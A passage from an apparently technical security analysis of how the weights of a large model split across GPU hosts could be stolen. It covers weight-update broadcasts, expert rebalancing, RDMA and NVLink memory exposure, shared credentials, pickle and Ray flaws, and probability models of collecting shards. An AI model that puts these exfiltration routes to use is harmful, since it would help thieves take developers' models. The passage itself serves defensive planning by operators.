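None of these systems was built to stop a dishonest worker, though. WeightBridge works out the layout by having every worker report which parts of the checkpoint it loads. In Hao and colleagues' design, each worker records its own list of slices and then requests them from the trainers. An intruder could alter the report or the list to cover the entire model. To prevent this, the trainers would have to check each request against a layout that the operator had set independently, and neither paper describes such a check. These systems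 therefore limit what an intruder can collect by eavesdropping, but an intruder may still be able to request the whole model.

The trainers may also handle more of the model than their own shards. In LMSYS's faster method, the GPUs of each pipeline stage still gather that stage's weights before sending them on. For Kimi K2, the trainers occupied 32 hosts in eight stages, four per stage. Each host stored about 1/32 of the model for training, apart from duplicates, but saw about an eighth of it during an update. Hao and colleagues avoid most of this gathering by leaving experts where they are and having each worker fetch them from the GPUs that hold them. This change and gathering only within stages together cut the update time for Qwen3-235B from 25 seconds to 5.6.

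Some systems keep a complete copy of the weights on the trainers between updates. *RLBoost* (2025) uses rollout machines that a cloud provider can take away at short notice, so its trainers need to have the latest weights ready for new machines. Each training host copies the full model into ordinary memory for rollout machines to fetch, so an attacker who breaks into any one training host can steal the full model. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a system that sends weights from GPU to GPU without storing them in ordinary memory or remote storage on the way.

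Sending only the weights that have changed reduces the traffic much further. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that this made updates 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times smaller with compression, without losing accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an update could shrink from 140 GB to about 1.4 GB. On its own, one such update would give a thief only a small, scattered part of the model, but a thief who already had an earlier version and saved every update since could reproduce the current model exactly. If the developer had started from an openly released model, the thief could download that earlier version for free. vLLM's method for sparse updates sends every worker the same changes, including those to parts of the model that the worker doesn't hold.

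### Moving experts and recovery copies

When a load balancer moves experts between hosts, each move can bring an intruder new weights. Take a host that holds 16 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, as in DeepSeek's 18-host decode group, and suppose that every rebalancing gives it 16 new ones at random. After t different sets of experts, the share of routed experts that have been on the host at some point is, on average:

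1 − (15/16)ᵗ

The intruder would have collected 48% of the experts after ten sets and 96% after 50. With 58 expert layers, the intruder would need about 150 sets to collect all but one expert in the whole model. At one rebalancing an hour, that would take about six days.

Real load balancers move experts in response to demand, not at random, so a host might keep most of its experts for weeks if demand is steady, and an intruder might never see some of the others. An operator can also limit the exposure by moving experts only between GPUs in the same host, though this spreads the load less evenly. How fast an intruder's coverage grows in practice depends on how many experts reach each host for the first time, which an operator could log.

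Recovery copies also put weights on additional hosts. A large training job loses machines regularly, and reading a checkpoint from storage is slow, so a developer may keep a recent copy in the memory of other machines. Suppose each of eight hosts stores an eighth of a model plus a backup of one neighbour's eighth. One host then has a quarter of the model, and four well-chosen hosts have all of it.

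*Checkmate* (2025) keeps its recovery copies on separate machines called shadow nodes. The network sends these machines a duplicate of the gradient traffic. They keep a checkpoint up to date by calculating new weights from the previous weights and the gradients, so they don't need to receive the new weights. Gradients can therefore be useful to a thief who already has a recent copy of the model and the optimizer's state, the record that training software uses to turn gradients into updates. Shadow nodes also need as much protection as training hosts. How much a thief could steal from one shadow node depends on how the operator divides the checkpoint among them.

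### Reaching into another host's memory

Several of the faster systems use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data between two hosts' memory. LMSYS explains that the cards bypass the operating system's normal networking software, and that one host can start a read or write without any action by the other host's processor. This makes transfers fast but hard for the receiving host to detect. In Licker and colleagues' system, the rollout hosts do not detect that new weights are arriving.

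RDMA gives other hosts access only to memory regions that a program has registered. Registering a region produces a key, and another host needs both the key and the region's address to reach it. An intruder on one host can therefore reach only the regions whose keys it has or can get. SGLang, for example, has a call that returns the registration details of a running model's weights, so an operator should restrict who can make that call.

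Writing weights to another host limits theft better than letting that host read them, provided that the sender decides what to send. Licker and colleagues' library can write to another host's memory but doesn't offer remote reads. A trainer that holds a key to a rollout host could use the library to damage the weights there but not to copy them. Hao and colleagues let workers read from buffers on the trainers, so in their design a key gives access to whatever weights the trainer has put in the buffer.

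Even a system that only writes can help an attacker choose targets. Before the first update, Licker and colleagues' controller works out which training GPU will send each parameter to which rollout GPU, then sends this schedule to all the training GPUs. An intruder on one trainer could read the schedule to learn where every part of the model is.

Rack-scale systems go further by letting GPUs in different hosts share memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. A 72-GPU rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, according to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide*. By default, all 72 GPUs can communicate with one another, but NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes how an administrator can divide them into separate partitions. Within a partition, a service called IMEX coordinates the sharing, and one host has to export a piece of GPU memory before another can import it.

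NVIDIA separates users with IMEX channels, which are device files that each host's operating system protects with ordinary permissions. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* recommends giving each user exactly one channel, the same one on every host where that user has a job. It also shows that this isolation fails if everyone has access to channel 0, because the driver picks the lowest-numbered channel a user can open, and so everyone uses channel 0.

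Cluster software adds its own limits. AWS configures IMEX for each job with the network addresses of that job's hosts, according to its *Configure UltraServer instances*. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters, has a mode in which the operator manages IMEX directly on the hosts. In that mode, all workloads in the same IMEX domain share channel 0.

These permissions protect one job or user from another, but the hosts that serve a single copy of a model normally belong to the same job and run under the same user, so even a correctly configured channel doesn't separate them. An intruder with administrator rights could probably also change the channel permissions on the compromised host, since that host's own operating system enforces them. Splitting the rack into partitions may be a firmer barrier, but it can't separate hosts that need NVLink to run the model together.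 Protection then depends on which memory the serving program exports. If it exports only activation buffers, a neighbouring host can't import the weights through IMEX. If it exports the weights themselves, an intruder on one tray may be able to read them from the others in seconds.

The table compares the routes. The times are for the cited examples and don't include getting the stolen weights out of the data center.

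| Route | What one host receives | Time for a complete copy | Can the design avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, normal operation | Activations | Never, by this route alone | It already does |
| Fully sharded training | Every layer, usually twice per step | One forward pass | Partly, by adding pipeline stages or expert groups |
| Hybrid sharding with one group per host | Gradients; the host already stores all the weights | Already there | Only with a different layout |
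| Cutting up the checkpoint while loading | Access to the whole checkpoint | One load (about 3 minutes for 405 billion parameters) | Yes, by cutting in advance and giving each host only its own files |
| Shared storage credential | Any checkpoint that the credential opens | Minutes for 1 TB | Yes, with separate credentials for each host |
| Reinforcement-learning update by broadcast | The whole model, every update | 53 seconds for Kimi K2 | Yes, by sending each host its own part |
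| Reinforcement-learning update in parts | About a quarter of the model, with four hosts per copy | Never, if trainers check requests | It already does, for honest hosts |
| Full copy in a trainer's ordinary memory | The whole model, every update | Already there after one update | Yes, by sending weights directly between GPUs |
| Moving experts between hosts | Some new experts at each move | About 150 random sets; possibly never | Yes, by moving experts only within a host |
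| Recovery copies | A neighbour's shard, or gradients and a starting copy | Depends on how the copies are divided | Yes, by keeping them off training and serving hosts |
| RDMA or multi-host NVLink | Whatever memory other hosts register or export | Seconds, if they expose all the weights | Mostly, by exposing only buffers without weights |

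## How many hosts an attacker must compromise

If an operator has closed every route by which one host could obtain the rest of the weights, an attacker must collect them from several hosts. A simple probability model can estimate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the operator splits the weights into S equal, non-overlapping shards, puts one shard on each host, and runs R replicas. Each shard is then on R hosts, and the cluster has S × R hosts. Suppose also that the attacker compromises each host with probability p, independently of the others.

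### Coverage and the complete set

The attacker misses a shard only if all R hosts that hold it stay secure, which has a probability of (1 − p)^R. The chance of getting the shard is one minus this number. Because the shards are equal in size, this is also the share of the model that the attacker gets on average:

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^R

An attacker who wants the complete model needs all S shards. Since the hosts fall independently, the probabilities multiply:

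chance of a complete set = [1 − (1 − p)^R]^S

DeepSeek's decode group of March 2025 had 18 hosts, so let S be 18. For illustration, let p be 10%.

| Replicas | Hosts in the cluster | Expected coverage | Chance of a complete set | Hosts needed if the attacker can choose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10% | 10^-18 | 18 |
| 10 | 180 | 65% | 0.0004 | 18 |
| 50 | 900 | 99.5% | 0.91 | 18 |

With ten replicas, the attacker compromises 18 hosts on average, as many as make up one replica. But some of these hosts usually hold duplicate shards, so the attacker typically gets about 12 different ones. The chance of getting at least 16 of the 18 shards is 2.4%, more than 50 times the chance of getting all 18. If a model missing one or two shards is still useful to a thief, the chance of getting a complete set understates the risk.

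Replicas defeat the split in this example. The attacker's chance of getting a complete set of shards reaches 50% at about 31 replicas if p is 10%, and at about 326 replicas if p is 1%. In both cases, the attacker has compromised a little over three hosts per shard on average. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the same trade-off for cryptographic keys, where storing copies in several places protects against losing the key but increases the danger of a breach.

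Expected coverage doesn't depend on the number of shards, S, so splitting a model doesn't reduce the average amount that an attacker steals. Suppose each host independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. If one host holds the only copy, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting the whole model. If 18 hosts hold one shard each, the attacker has an 85% chance of getting at least one shard and almost no chance of getting them all, but the average is still 10% of the model. Splitting helps the operator only if part of a model is worth less than its proportional share of the whole.

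Splitting also helps much less when S is small. DeepSeek's prefill groups had four hosts each. With ten replicas, an attacker has an 18% chance of collecting a complete set from four-host groups, about 400 times the chance with 18-host groups. If a service runs both kinds, most of the risk comes from the prefill hosts.

DeepSeek copies a small part of the model to every host, so real shards also overlap there. With one replica, this overlap raises expected coverage from 10% to about 12%, a small increase compared with the effect of replicas.

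### Attackers who choose their hosts

For every row of the table, an attacker who knows which host holds which shard needs to compromise only 18 hosts. Extra replicas make this attack easier, because if one host is well defended, the attacker can try another that holds the same shard.

An attacker might need to compromise fewer than 18 hosts. Depending on where the spare copies of experts in DeepSeek's decode group are placed, 16 hosts could together hold every expert.

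*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes static attackers, whose choice of targets doesn't depend on what they observe, from adaptive attackers, who choose new targets as they learn about the system. The formulas above describe a static attacker. An intruder who reads a cluster's configuration files after the first break-in becomes adaptive and needs to break into only S hosts.

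### Waiting for the other shards

An intruder can also stay on one host and wait. Operators reassign shards when hosts fail, restart or change jobs. Suppose the compromised host receives one of the 18 shards at random each time, and the intruder keeps a copy of every shard that arrives.

The first shard is always new. After that, the chance that the next one is new is 17/18, then 16/18, and so on down to 1/18 for the last missing shard. If an event has a probability of 1/18, it takes 18 attempts on average, so the expected total is:

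18/18 + 18/17 + 18/16 + … + 18/1 ≈ 63 assignments

An intruder collects half the shards within about 12 assignments, but the last shard alone takes 18 on average. The total varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 21, and the intruder would need 103 assignments for a 95% chance of collecting every shard. At one assignment per day, collecting them all would take about nine weeks on average, or about three weeks with three compromised hosts.

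This is faster than collecting experts from a load balancer, which took about 150 random sets in the earlier example, because the experts here move in 18 fixed bundles. In that example the experts moved individually, so the intruder had to wait for thousands of separate items.

The same sum applies to an attacker who compromises hosts at random in a cluster with many replicas. That attacker needs about 63 hosts on average, compared with 18 for one who knows the layout. Hiding the layout therefore multiplies the number of hosts needed by about 3.5, which is useful but not decisive.

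Long and colleagues give a more general formula for their network of volunteers. In their version, p is the share of all machines that the attacker owns, and the network assigns machines at random to the S × R places in each of T time steps. The chance that the attacker eventually sees every stage is:

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S

The formula assumes that the network hides the assignments, that the attacker owns only a small share of the machines, and that there are many more machines than places. It also assumes that weights from different times still fit together. Long and colleagues expect p to be between 0.001% and 1%, R between 3 and 100, and S between 10 and 100. T can reach millions or billions, so they conclude that the attacker is almost certain to succeed unless the network makes it hard to switch stages.

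Success takes longer than the paper's estimate, which is that even a small p can ensure it once T is about 1/(pR). The approximation (pRT)^S holds only while pRT is far below 1. At T = 1/(pR), the exact formula gives an attacker on an 18-stage model about a 0.03% chance of success. A 50% chance takes about 3.3 times as many steps. For an attacker who owns 0.01% of the machines in a network with ten replicas, that means about 3,300 steps instead of 1,000. The difference hardly matters if the network runs for millions of steps.

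The exact formula depends on R and T only through their product. It also applies to an ordinary cluster where hosts keep their shards but each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised in every period. In that cluster, an attacker has a 91% chance of collecting a complete set of shards from ten replicas over five periods, the same as from 50 replicas over one. Evicting the attacker after each period doesn't change this, because the attacker keeps the shards already stolen.

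An operator can slow a patient intruder by always giving a host the same shard. Long and colleagues suggest a similar rule for volunteers' machines. During training, the weights also keep changing, especially early on, so shards stolen at different times may not fit together. A finished model lacks this protection unless the operator changes its weights, as some designs do.

### When all the hosts fall together

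An attacker who steals an administrator's password, or finds a flaw in software that every host runs, doesn't need 18 separate break-ins. Let c be the probability of an event that opens every host at once. The chance of a complete set becomes:

c + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^R]^S

The table again uses 18 shards and a 10% chance that each host falls separately.

| Chance of a common cause (c) | One replica | 10 replicas | 50 replicas |
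|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^-18 | 0.04% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.04% | 91% |

With one replica, a one-in-a-thousand common cause is 10^15 times as likely to give the attacker the whole model as 18 independent break-ins are. Even a one-in-a-billion common cause would be a billion times as likely to do so. With 50 replicas, c hardly matters because separate break-ins already make a complete theft likely. Common causes are therefore the main risk in the clusters where splitting seemed to protect the model.

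They also limit what an operator can gain by splitting the model further. If c is 0.1% and there is one replica, splitting the model across four hosts instead of two cuts the chance of a complete theft from 1.1% to 0.11%. Splitting it across 18 only lowers the chance to 0.10%.

An operator can't work out c from how often individual hosts are compromised. Suppose each host has a 10% chance of being compromised overall. If all of that risk is independent, the chance of losing a complete set from one replica is 10^-18. If one percentage point of that risk comes from a common cause, the chance is about 1%. Expected coverage is 10% in both cases.

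An attacker can also compromise hosts in groups. If the 18 hosts belong to three groups of six, each with its own administrators and credentials, one stolen password might give access to six hosts. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each whole group, the chance of getting everything is 0.1%, the same as if there were only three hosts. S should therefore count the groups that an attacker has to break into separately.

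Brandão and colleagues consider diversity between machines, such as different operating systems and vendors, when they discuss how likely an attacker is to compromise several of them. AI clusters tend to be more uniform. vLLM's manual recommends an identical software environment on every host, which makes a cluster easier to run but lets one flaw affect all of them.

Splitting can even make a complete theft more likely, because it gives attackers more places to start. When one replica is split across 18 hosts, there is an 85% chance that at least one is compromised, compared with 10% for a single host. Suppose an intruder who gets into any host then has a chance s of reaching all the others. The attacker's chance of getting the whole model is about 0.85 × s. If s is above 12%, this exceeds the 10% risk of keeping the only copy on one host. Brandão and colleagues likewise warn that splitting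 a key can make an attack easier, because every share adds to the attack surface.

### What an operator would have to measure

The formulas follow from their assumptions by arithmetic, but whether a cluster meets those assumptions has to be checked against evidence. An operator can look up S, R and how often hosts change shards. It has to estimate p, c and s from incidents and security tests, so those values will be much less certain.

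The assumption that hosts are compromised independently matters most, because the figure of 10^-18 comes from multiplying 18 small probabilities, and the compromises may not be independent. Expected coverage is less sensitive to this assumption because it requires independence only among the R hosts that hold the same shard. Correlation between hosts with different shards doesn't change the average.

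The calculation also assumes that a compromised host exposes only its own shard. Suppose a cluster has ten replicas on 180 hosts, and one host has a complete checkpoint on its disk. With p at 10%, the chance of a complete theft rises from 0.04% to about 10%. In this example, a single misplaced copy raises the risk more than a common cause with a probability of 1%.

p may also differ between hosts and between layouts. A host that faces the internet is easier to attack than one that only exchanges activations with its neighbours. Brandão and colleagues point out that a split system may be more secure even if each part is easier to compromise, for instance because the parts are also easier to patch. An operator may be tempted to delay an urgent update that would take its only server out of service, but with spare replicas it can take one out of service to update it.

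### Slices and secret shares

Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, protects split data much better than slicing does. An attacker who steals 17 of a model's 18 equal slices has 94% of its weights. If the weights were split with a secret-sharing scheme that requires all 18 shares, 17 shares would reveal nothing about them.

Shamir showed how to do this with polynomials. Suppose an operator wants to hide one weight, stored as the number 37, so that any two of three hosts can recover it. All calculations use the remainder after division by 101. The operator picks a random slope, say 20, and draws the line 37 + 20x. Each host receives one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 77 and 97. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the weight.

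To an intruder who has only the 57, all 101 possible weights remain equally likely, because each weight from 0 to 100 has exactly one slope that gives 57 at x = 1. To require k shares instead of two, the operator uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1.

Secret sharing also protects against an attacker who compromises hosts slowly. The operator can pick a new random polynomial with the same secret and replace all the shares. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so the attacker has to collect enough shares between two replacements. Brandão and colleagues explain that this resets the number of compromised shares to zero, provided that the hosts erase the old ones. Plain slices of the weights stolen months apart still fit together if the model hasn't changed.

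Secret sharing doesn't help if a single flaw gives an attacker control of every host, because the attacker then has every share. It also takes far more memory. According to Brandão and colleagues, each share must be as large as the secret to ensure that an incomplete set reveals nothing, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. For DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter, each of 18 hosts would need at least 671 GB, or about 12 TB in total, so splitting the model would no longer reduce the memory each host needs. Other schemes rely on the difficulty of breaking encryption to make shares up to k times smaller, where k is the number of shares needed to recover the secret. These schemes suit stored checkpoints.

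Ordinary software needs the actual weights to run a model, so the shares have to be combined first. In Shamir's example, a cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, and destroys it after use. A busy AI service would need its weights all the time, so one host would hold the rebuilt model for as long as the service ran, and an intruder on that host could copy it.

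The alternative is to compute with the shares directly. This works well for some digital signatures. Brandão and colleagues describe a version of RSA, a widely used signature method, in which three parties each process a message with their own share of the key. Multiplying the three results gives the ordinary signature without anyone rebuilding the key.

Language models are harder to run on shares because they alternate between multiplying matrices and applying nonlinear functions. If each host multiplies its share of a weight by the same known input, the results are shares of the product. But applying GeLU to each share doesn't produce shares of the right answer, so the hosts have to run a protocol in which they exchange disguised values. Revealing the intermediate results would save time, but an intruder who saw enough inputs and outputs of a matrix could solve for its weights.

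These protocols are slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and about eight minutes per token in another system. At five minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours.

Network traffic causes only part of the slowdown. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured small neural networks on a laptop with no network traffic, and protected computation still took 50 to 200 times as long as unprotected computation. Faster hardware and better protocols help with small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a system that processes 128 tokens with GPT-2, an early language model, in about 1.1 seconds on two GPUs. The run requires 0.78 GB of communication and 11.9 GB of keys prepared in advance. For BERT-base, another early model, the time rises from 1.1 seconds to an estimated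 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one.

Many of these systems use two servers, while the example in this section has 18 hosts. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests between 11 and 63 parties, using a form of secret sharing designed for larger groups. The parties ran on 11 ordinary cloud servers with 64 GB of memory each, which are very different from the hardware that serves a large language model.

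The security guarantees in *FuseFSS* assume that the two servers follow the protocol and don't pool their data. An intruder who controls one server can make it depart from the protocol, and an intruder who controls both can combine the servers' shares to recover the weights.

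## Whether a break-in stays on one host

The tiny probability of stealing 18 shards through separate break-ins applies only if controlling one host doesn't help an intruder take over the next. In V0, vLLM's older engine, it could help. When an operator used V0 to spread tensor parallelism over several hosts, one primary host coordinated the others by sending them messages. The other hosts read these messages with pickle, a Python data format that can also carry instructions, which can run when the message is read. According to *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, an intruder on the primary host could use this to compromise all the other hosts. An intruder elsewhere on the network might do the same by redirecting the hosts' traffic.

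Few current deployments are likely to have this flaw. vLLM's V0 engine has been off by default since version 0.8.0, the newer V1 engine is unaffected, and the maintainers didn't expect many operators to use tensor parallelism across hosts. They decided not to fix the flaw because they considered a repair too invasive, and they advised anyone with such a deployment to keep it on a secure network. The database nevertheless lists version 0.10.0 as fixed, so an operator with an old installation should check which engine it runs.

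Where the flaw exists, splitting the model further doesn't help. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each host, they have a 10% chance of compromising the primary host and, through it, all the others. The chance that the whole model is stolen is at least 10%, whether a replica has four hosts or 18. Keeping the only copy on a single host would also carry a 10% risk.

Other flaws let an intruder move in the opposite direction. heise online's *Vulnerability in PyTorch allows command injection via RPC on the master node* describes how an intruder on a worker host could run code on the master host that coordinates training. This is more dangerous for a split model because it has many workers and the intruder needs only one.

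### A flaw that spread by copying

In November 2025, Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, reported that six programs for serving models had the same unsafe pattern as V0's messaging code. All six read pickle messages from network connections without checking who had sent them. Oligo first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and found that developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it is adapted from vLLM, and the developers of Modular's Max Server borrowed from both.

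The Hacker News listed the state of the repairs when Oligo published its report. Combined with Oligo's own timeline, it looked like this:

| Program | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format for data only, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made the unaffected V1 engine the default; left V0 unrepaired |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message, in version 0.18.2 |
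| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (a research program) | No fix |

Not all of these repairs would hinder an intruder who already controls one host. With JSON or msgpack, a message from a compromised host can no longer carry instructions for the receiver to run. NVIDIA's check requires a code that a sender can compute only with a secret key. This blocks senders who lack the key, but if the compromised host has it for normal work, the intruder can sign harmful messages too.

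Oligo has a commercial interest in alarming readers, but most of the developers it contacted changed their software, which supports the technical finding. Its count of exposed systems is weaker evidence. Oligo found thousands of public internet connections that use the same messaging library, ZeroMQ, and wrote that some clearly belonged to AI services in production. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the count doesn't show how many AI clusters an attacker could enter.

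The copying also undermines the defence of running some replicas on vLLM and others on SGLang in the hope that no single flaw would let an attacker into both. In this case, both programs contained nearly the same vulnerable code.

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described two more pickle flaws in SGLang. One is in a module for generating images and other media, and the other is in a module that runs part of a model on separate machines. An attacker can exploit each flaw only if the operator has turned on the affected feature and left its network port within reach. CERT/CC lists lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one host to others, as a possible consequence. Version 0.5.10 fixes both flaws.

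vLLM's developers had to deal with another flaw in traffic between hosts. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*, it affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only when V0 used one particular method to transfer the KV cache, the stored attention data of a conversation. Services that separate prefill from decode have to make such transfers, so a flaw in this link could connect two groups of hosts that an operator regards as separate.

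### Hosts that trust one another by design

Fixing these flaws doesn't remove the trust between hosts. PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that the library's distributed features omit authorization and message encryption for performance reasons. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it, so anyone on the network can run code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. Those privileges are enough to steal the weights, because that user's programs must read the weights to compute with them.

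That policy comes from PyTorch 2.6.0, but the current edition of vLLM's *Security* repeats its main points and, like an earlier edition, warns that all communication between hosts is insecure by default. vLLM's move to the V1 engine closed one route between hosts but did not change the underlying assumption.

PyTorch's maintainers don't treat this openness as a vulnerability, so it can be hard to find in databases. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) rates a PyTorch flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but notes that several parties dispute the entry because the behaviour is intended. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user asks about a flaw like the one heise online described and is told that the US vulnerability database has rejected the entry, perhaps because PyTorch's policy allows distributed features only in trusted environments.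 An operator who searches for open vulnerabilities might find none and wrongly conclude that the hosts are isolated from one another.

vLLM's documentation recommends a dedicated network and a firewall that admits only the connections the service needs. These measures make the first break-in harder. They do little about the second, because all the hosts of a replica have to be on that network and talk to one another. An operator can also add encryption and identity checks with separate software, as vLLM suggests for organisations that must encrypt their traffic. This would stop eavesdropping by other machines, but a compromised host can present its own valid identity.

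An attacker may reach the internal network without controlling a host. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs code written by the model inside a container, a restricted environment on the host. The container has no network isolation by default, so someone who tricks the model into writing harmful code might reach PyTorch's internal connections and attack them. The tool is off unless an operator enables it, and vLLM's developers recommend stricter isolation for real services.

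Ray, an open-source program that distributes work over a cluster, can run vLLM on several hosts but requires even more trust. According to Ray's *Security*, anyone who can reach its control services can run any code on the cluster, and Ray doesn't distinguish an experiment from an attack. vLLM's documentation therefore treats a Ray cluster as a single trust domain, in which everyone who can run code is as trusted as the process that controls the service.

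If an intruder on any worker can use Ray to start programs on all the others, the chance that the break-in spreads from the first host is close to 100%. In the earlier example of one replica on 18 hosts, the chance that all the weights are stolen would then be about 85%, compared with 10% if one host held them all.

Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token authentication, which requires a password-like token for access. Its developers present this as an extra layer and still tell operators to isolate the network. They also recommend separate clusters for workloads that need protection from one another. An operator can run a test deployment and the public service on separate clusters, but can't separate hosts that Ray has to coordinate as one replica.

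### Shared credentials, storage and software

Hosts can also be compromised together because they share something outside the model's own traffic, such as the passwords and keys that a service needs for cloud storage or model downloads. When vLLM runs on several hosts with a recent version of its Ray software, it copies nearly all of the controlling process's environment variables to the workers. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and operators often put credentials in them. A worker may therefore receive the key to a storage system it doesn't need, and an intruder on that worker could download the complete checkpoint without attacking another host.

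An operator can stop vLLM from copying credentials by listing the environment variables to exclude, or by keeping credentials out of the environment. Both measures take less work than redesigning how a model runs.

A compromised host can also attack other hosts through shared storage, by leaving harmful files there for them to use. vLLM loads files from its cache without checking whether anyone has altered them, and some of these files can contain code. The documentation therefore tells operators to let only the account that runs vLLM write to the cache. That rule is not enough if every host runs vLLM under the same account and uses the same cache directory. Giving each host a separate cache directory would remove this route.

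If hosts run identical software, the same attack can work on all of them at once. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a flaw in vLLM's support for two families of models, in which a fixed setting overrides the operator's choice to block code that comes with a model. A malicious model from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, could then run its own code. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM versions before 0.22.0 that has a similar result. If every host of a replica loads the same malicious model, the attacker may compromise all of them in one step.

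A company that serves only its own secret model would not normally download it from Hugging Face, so these two flaws threaten it less directly. The danger is greater if its engineers test other people's models on the same cluster or on machines with the same storage credentials.

Cluster management software needs the most protection because its administrators must be able to start programs on every host. Google Cloud warns that its method for separating Ray clusters within one Kubernetes cluster is suitable only for trusted code and for teams that trust one another with their data. It recommends separate Kubernetes clusters for stronger isolation. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster. These defaults reduce the number of clusters left open by mistake, but the platform's administrators can still reach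 every host.

### How far real intruders got

In November 2025, attackers were using this kind of access to take over GPU clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against Ray clusters whose control interface anyone on the internet could use without a password. The attackers' program got a list of all the working hosts in a cluster from Ray, then used Ray to start a job on each one. The attackers didn't need a second flaw or a separate break-in for each host. In at least one case, an attacker's connection stayed open for 22 hours.

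Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand when the company first reported such attacks in March 2024. They confirmed that only some were vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys set up to study attackers. Most of the attackers' activity was aimed at mining cryptocurrency. The attackers looked for NVIDIA A100 GPUs, limited processor use to about 60%, and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring.

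Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* also lists proprietary AI models, datasets and cloud credentials among the things the attackers stole. Wiz doesn't describe the models as large ones split across hosts. A leading AI developer probably wouldn't leave its control interface open to the internet, so how the attackers got in is a poor guide to the risk such a company faces. How they spread inside the cluster is more informative, because it depended on an ordinary scheduler function that a well-protected cluster also has.

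Intruders crossed between entire supercomputers in May 2020. RWTH Aachen's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023) says that a little under a dozen European supercomputers went offline at the same time. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported incidents in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. The attackers had apparently obtained the SSH keys of researchers with accounts on several clusters, according to Furnass (2020) in *Securely accessing remote Linux machines*. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote machine, and a key can take the place of a password.

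Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives an unusually detailed account of the attack from the University of Bath, where he led the response. He found strong evidence that the attack hit Germany before it reached the UK, probably through ARCHER, the national supercomputer. Researchers like to have accounts on as many machines as they can, and SSH keeps files that record which machines a user has visited and how to log in to others. An intruder who takes over one account can use these files to find other machines to break into. A cluster's administrators can't tell whether a user's private key, stored on another machine, is protected by a passphrase.

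Bath learned on 12 May that one affected account had access to its cluster, Balena. That evening, the system administrator saw no sign that the intruder had gained full control. By the next afternoon, he believed that the intruder had compromised Balena, and the university took it offline for nine days. The response team treated 3 to 15 May as the period of the attack, so the intruder may have had over a week to act before anyone at Bath knew to look for a break-in. At another centre, staff found that the intruder had gained administrator rights.

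Nobody at Bath could determine whether the intruder had taken anything. Six years later, according to Davenport, people without access to classified information still don't know which flaw the attackers used. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported at the time that none of the affected organisations had published details. The public record shows that the attackers used stolen keys to move from one institution to another, but not how many hosts they controlled inside each cluster.

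AI developers have the same weakness if their engineers use one key for test, training and production clusters. Putting the shards in separate clusters would then barely slow an intruder.

### Break-ins that stay contained

Some attacks stay on one host. A thief who carries a server out of a data center disconnects it from the others, and its GPUs lose the weights in their memory when the power is cut. The thief gets only what is on the server's disks. That may be one shard if the operator split the checkpoint in advance, the whole model if the host kept a full copy, or nothing readable if the operator encrypted the disks properly. Any passwords on the server work only until the operator revokes them.

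Other flaws give an attacker no direct way to reach a second machine. Besides the two network flaws in SGLang, CERT/CC described one in a script that developers use to replay crash data. The attacker has to get a malicious file onto a machine and wait for someone to run the script on that file, and the attacker's code then runs only on that machine. An intruder could still search it for credentials, but if it has none and can't connect freely to other machines, the break-in might stay there.

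Even with V0's flaw, an intruder on a non-primary host couldn't simply send harmful messages back through the same channel, because the primary host was the sender. The intruder would have needed to redirect network traffic, find another flaw or steal a credential. Most break-ins to a single host in such a cluster could therefore have stayed on that host, at least for a while.

VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) reports that, during the supercomputer attacks, repeated checks of the Flemish centres' clusters had so far found nothing abnormal. The centres still revoked all SSH keys that users had uploaded before 20 May, effective 27 May. The checks don't show whether the attackers had tried to get in, but revoking the keys made any stolen ones useless.

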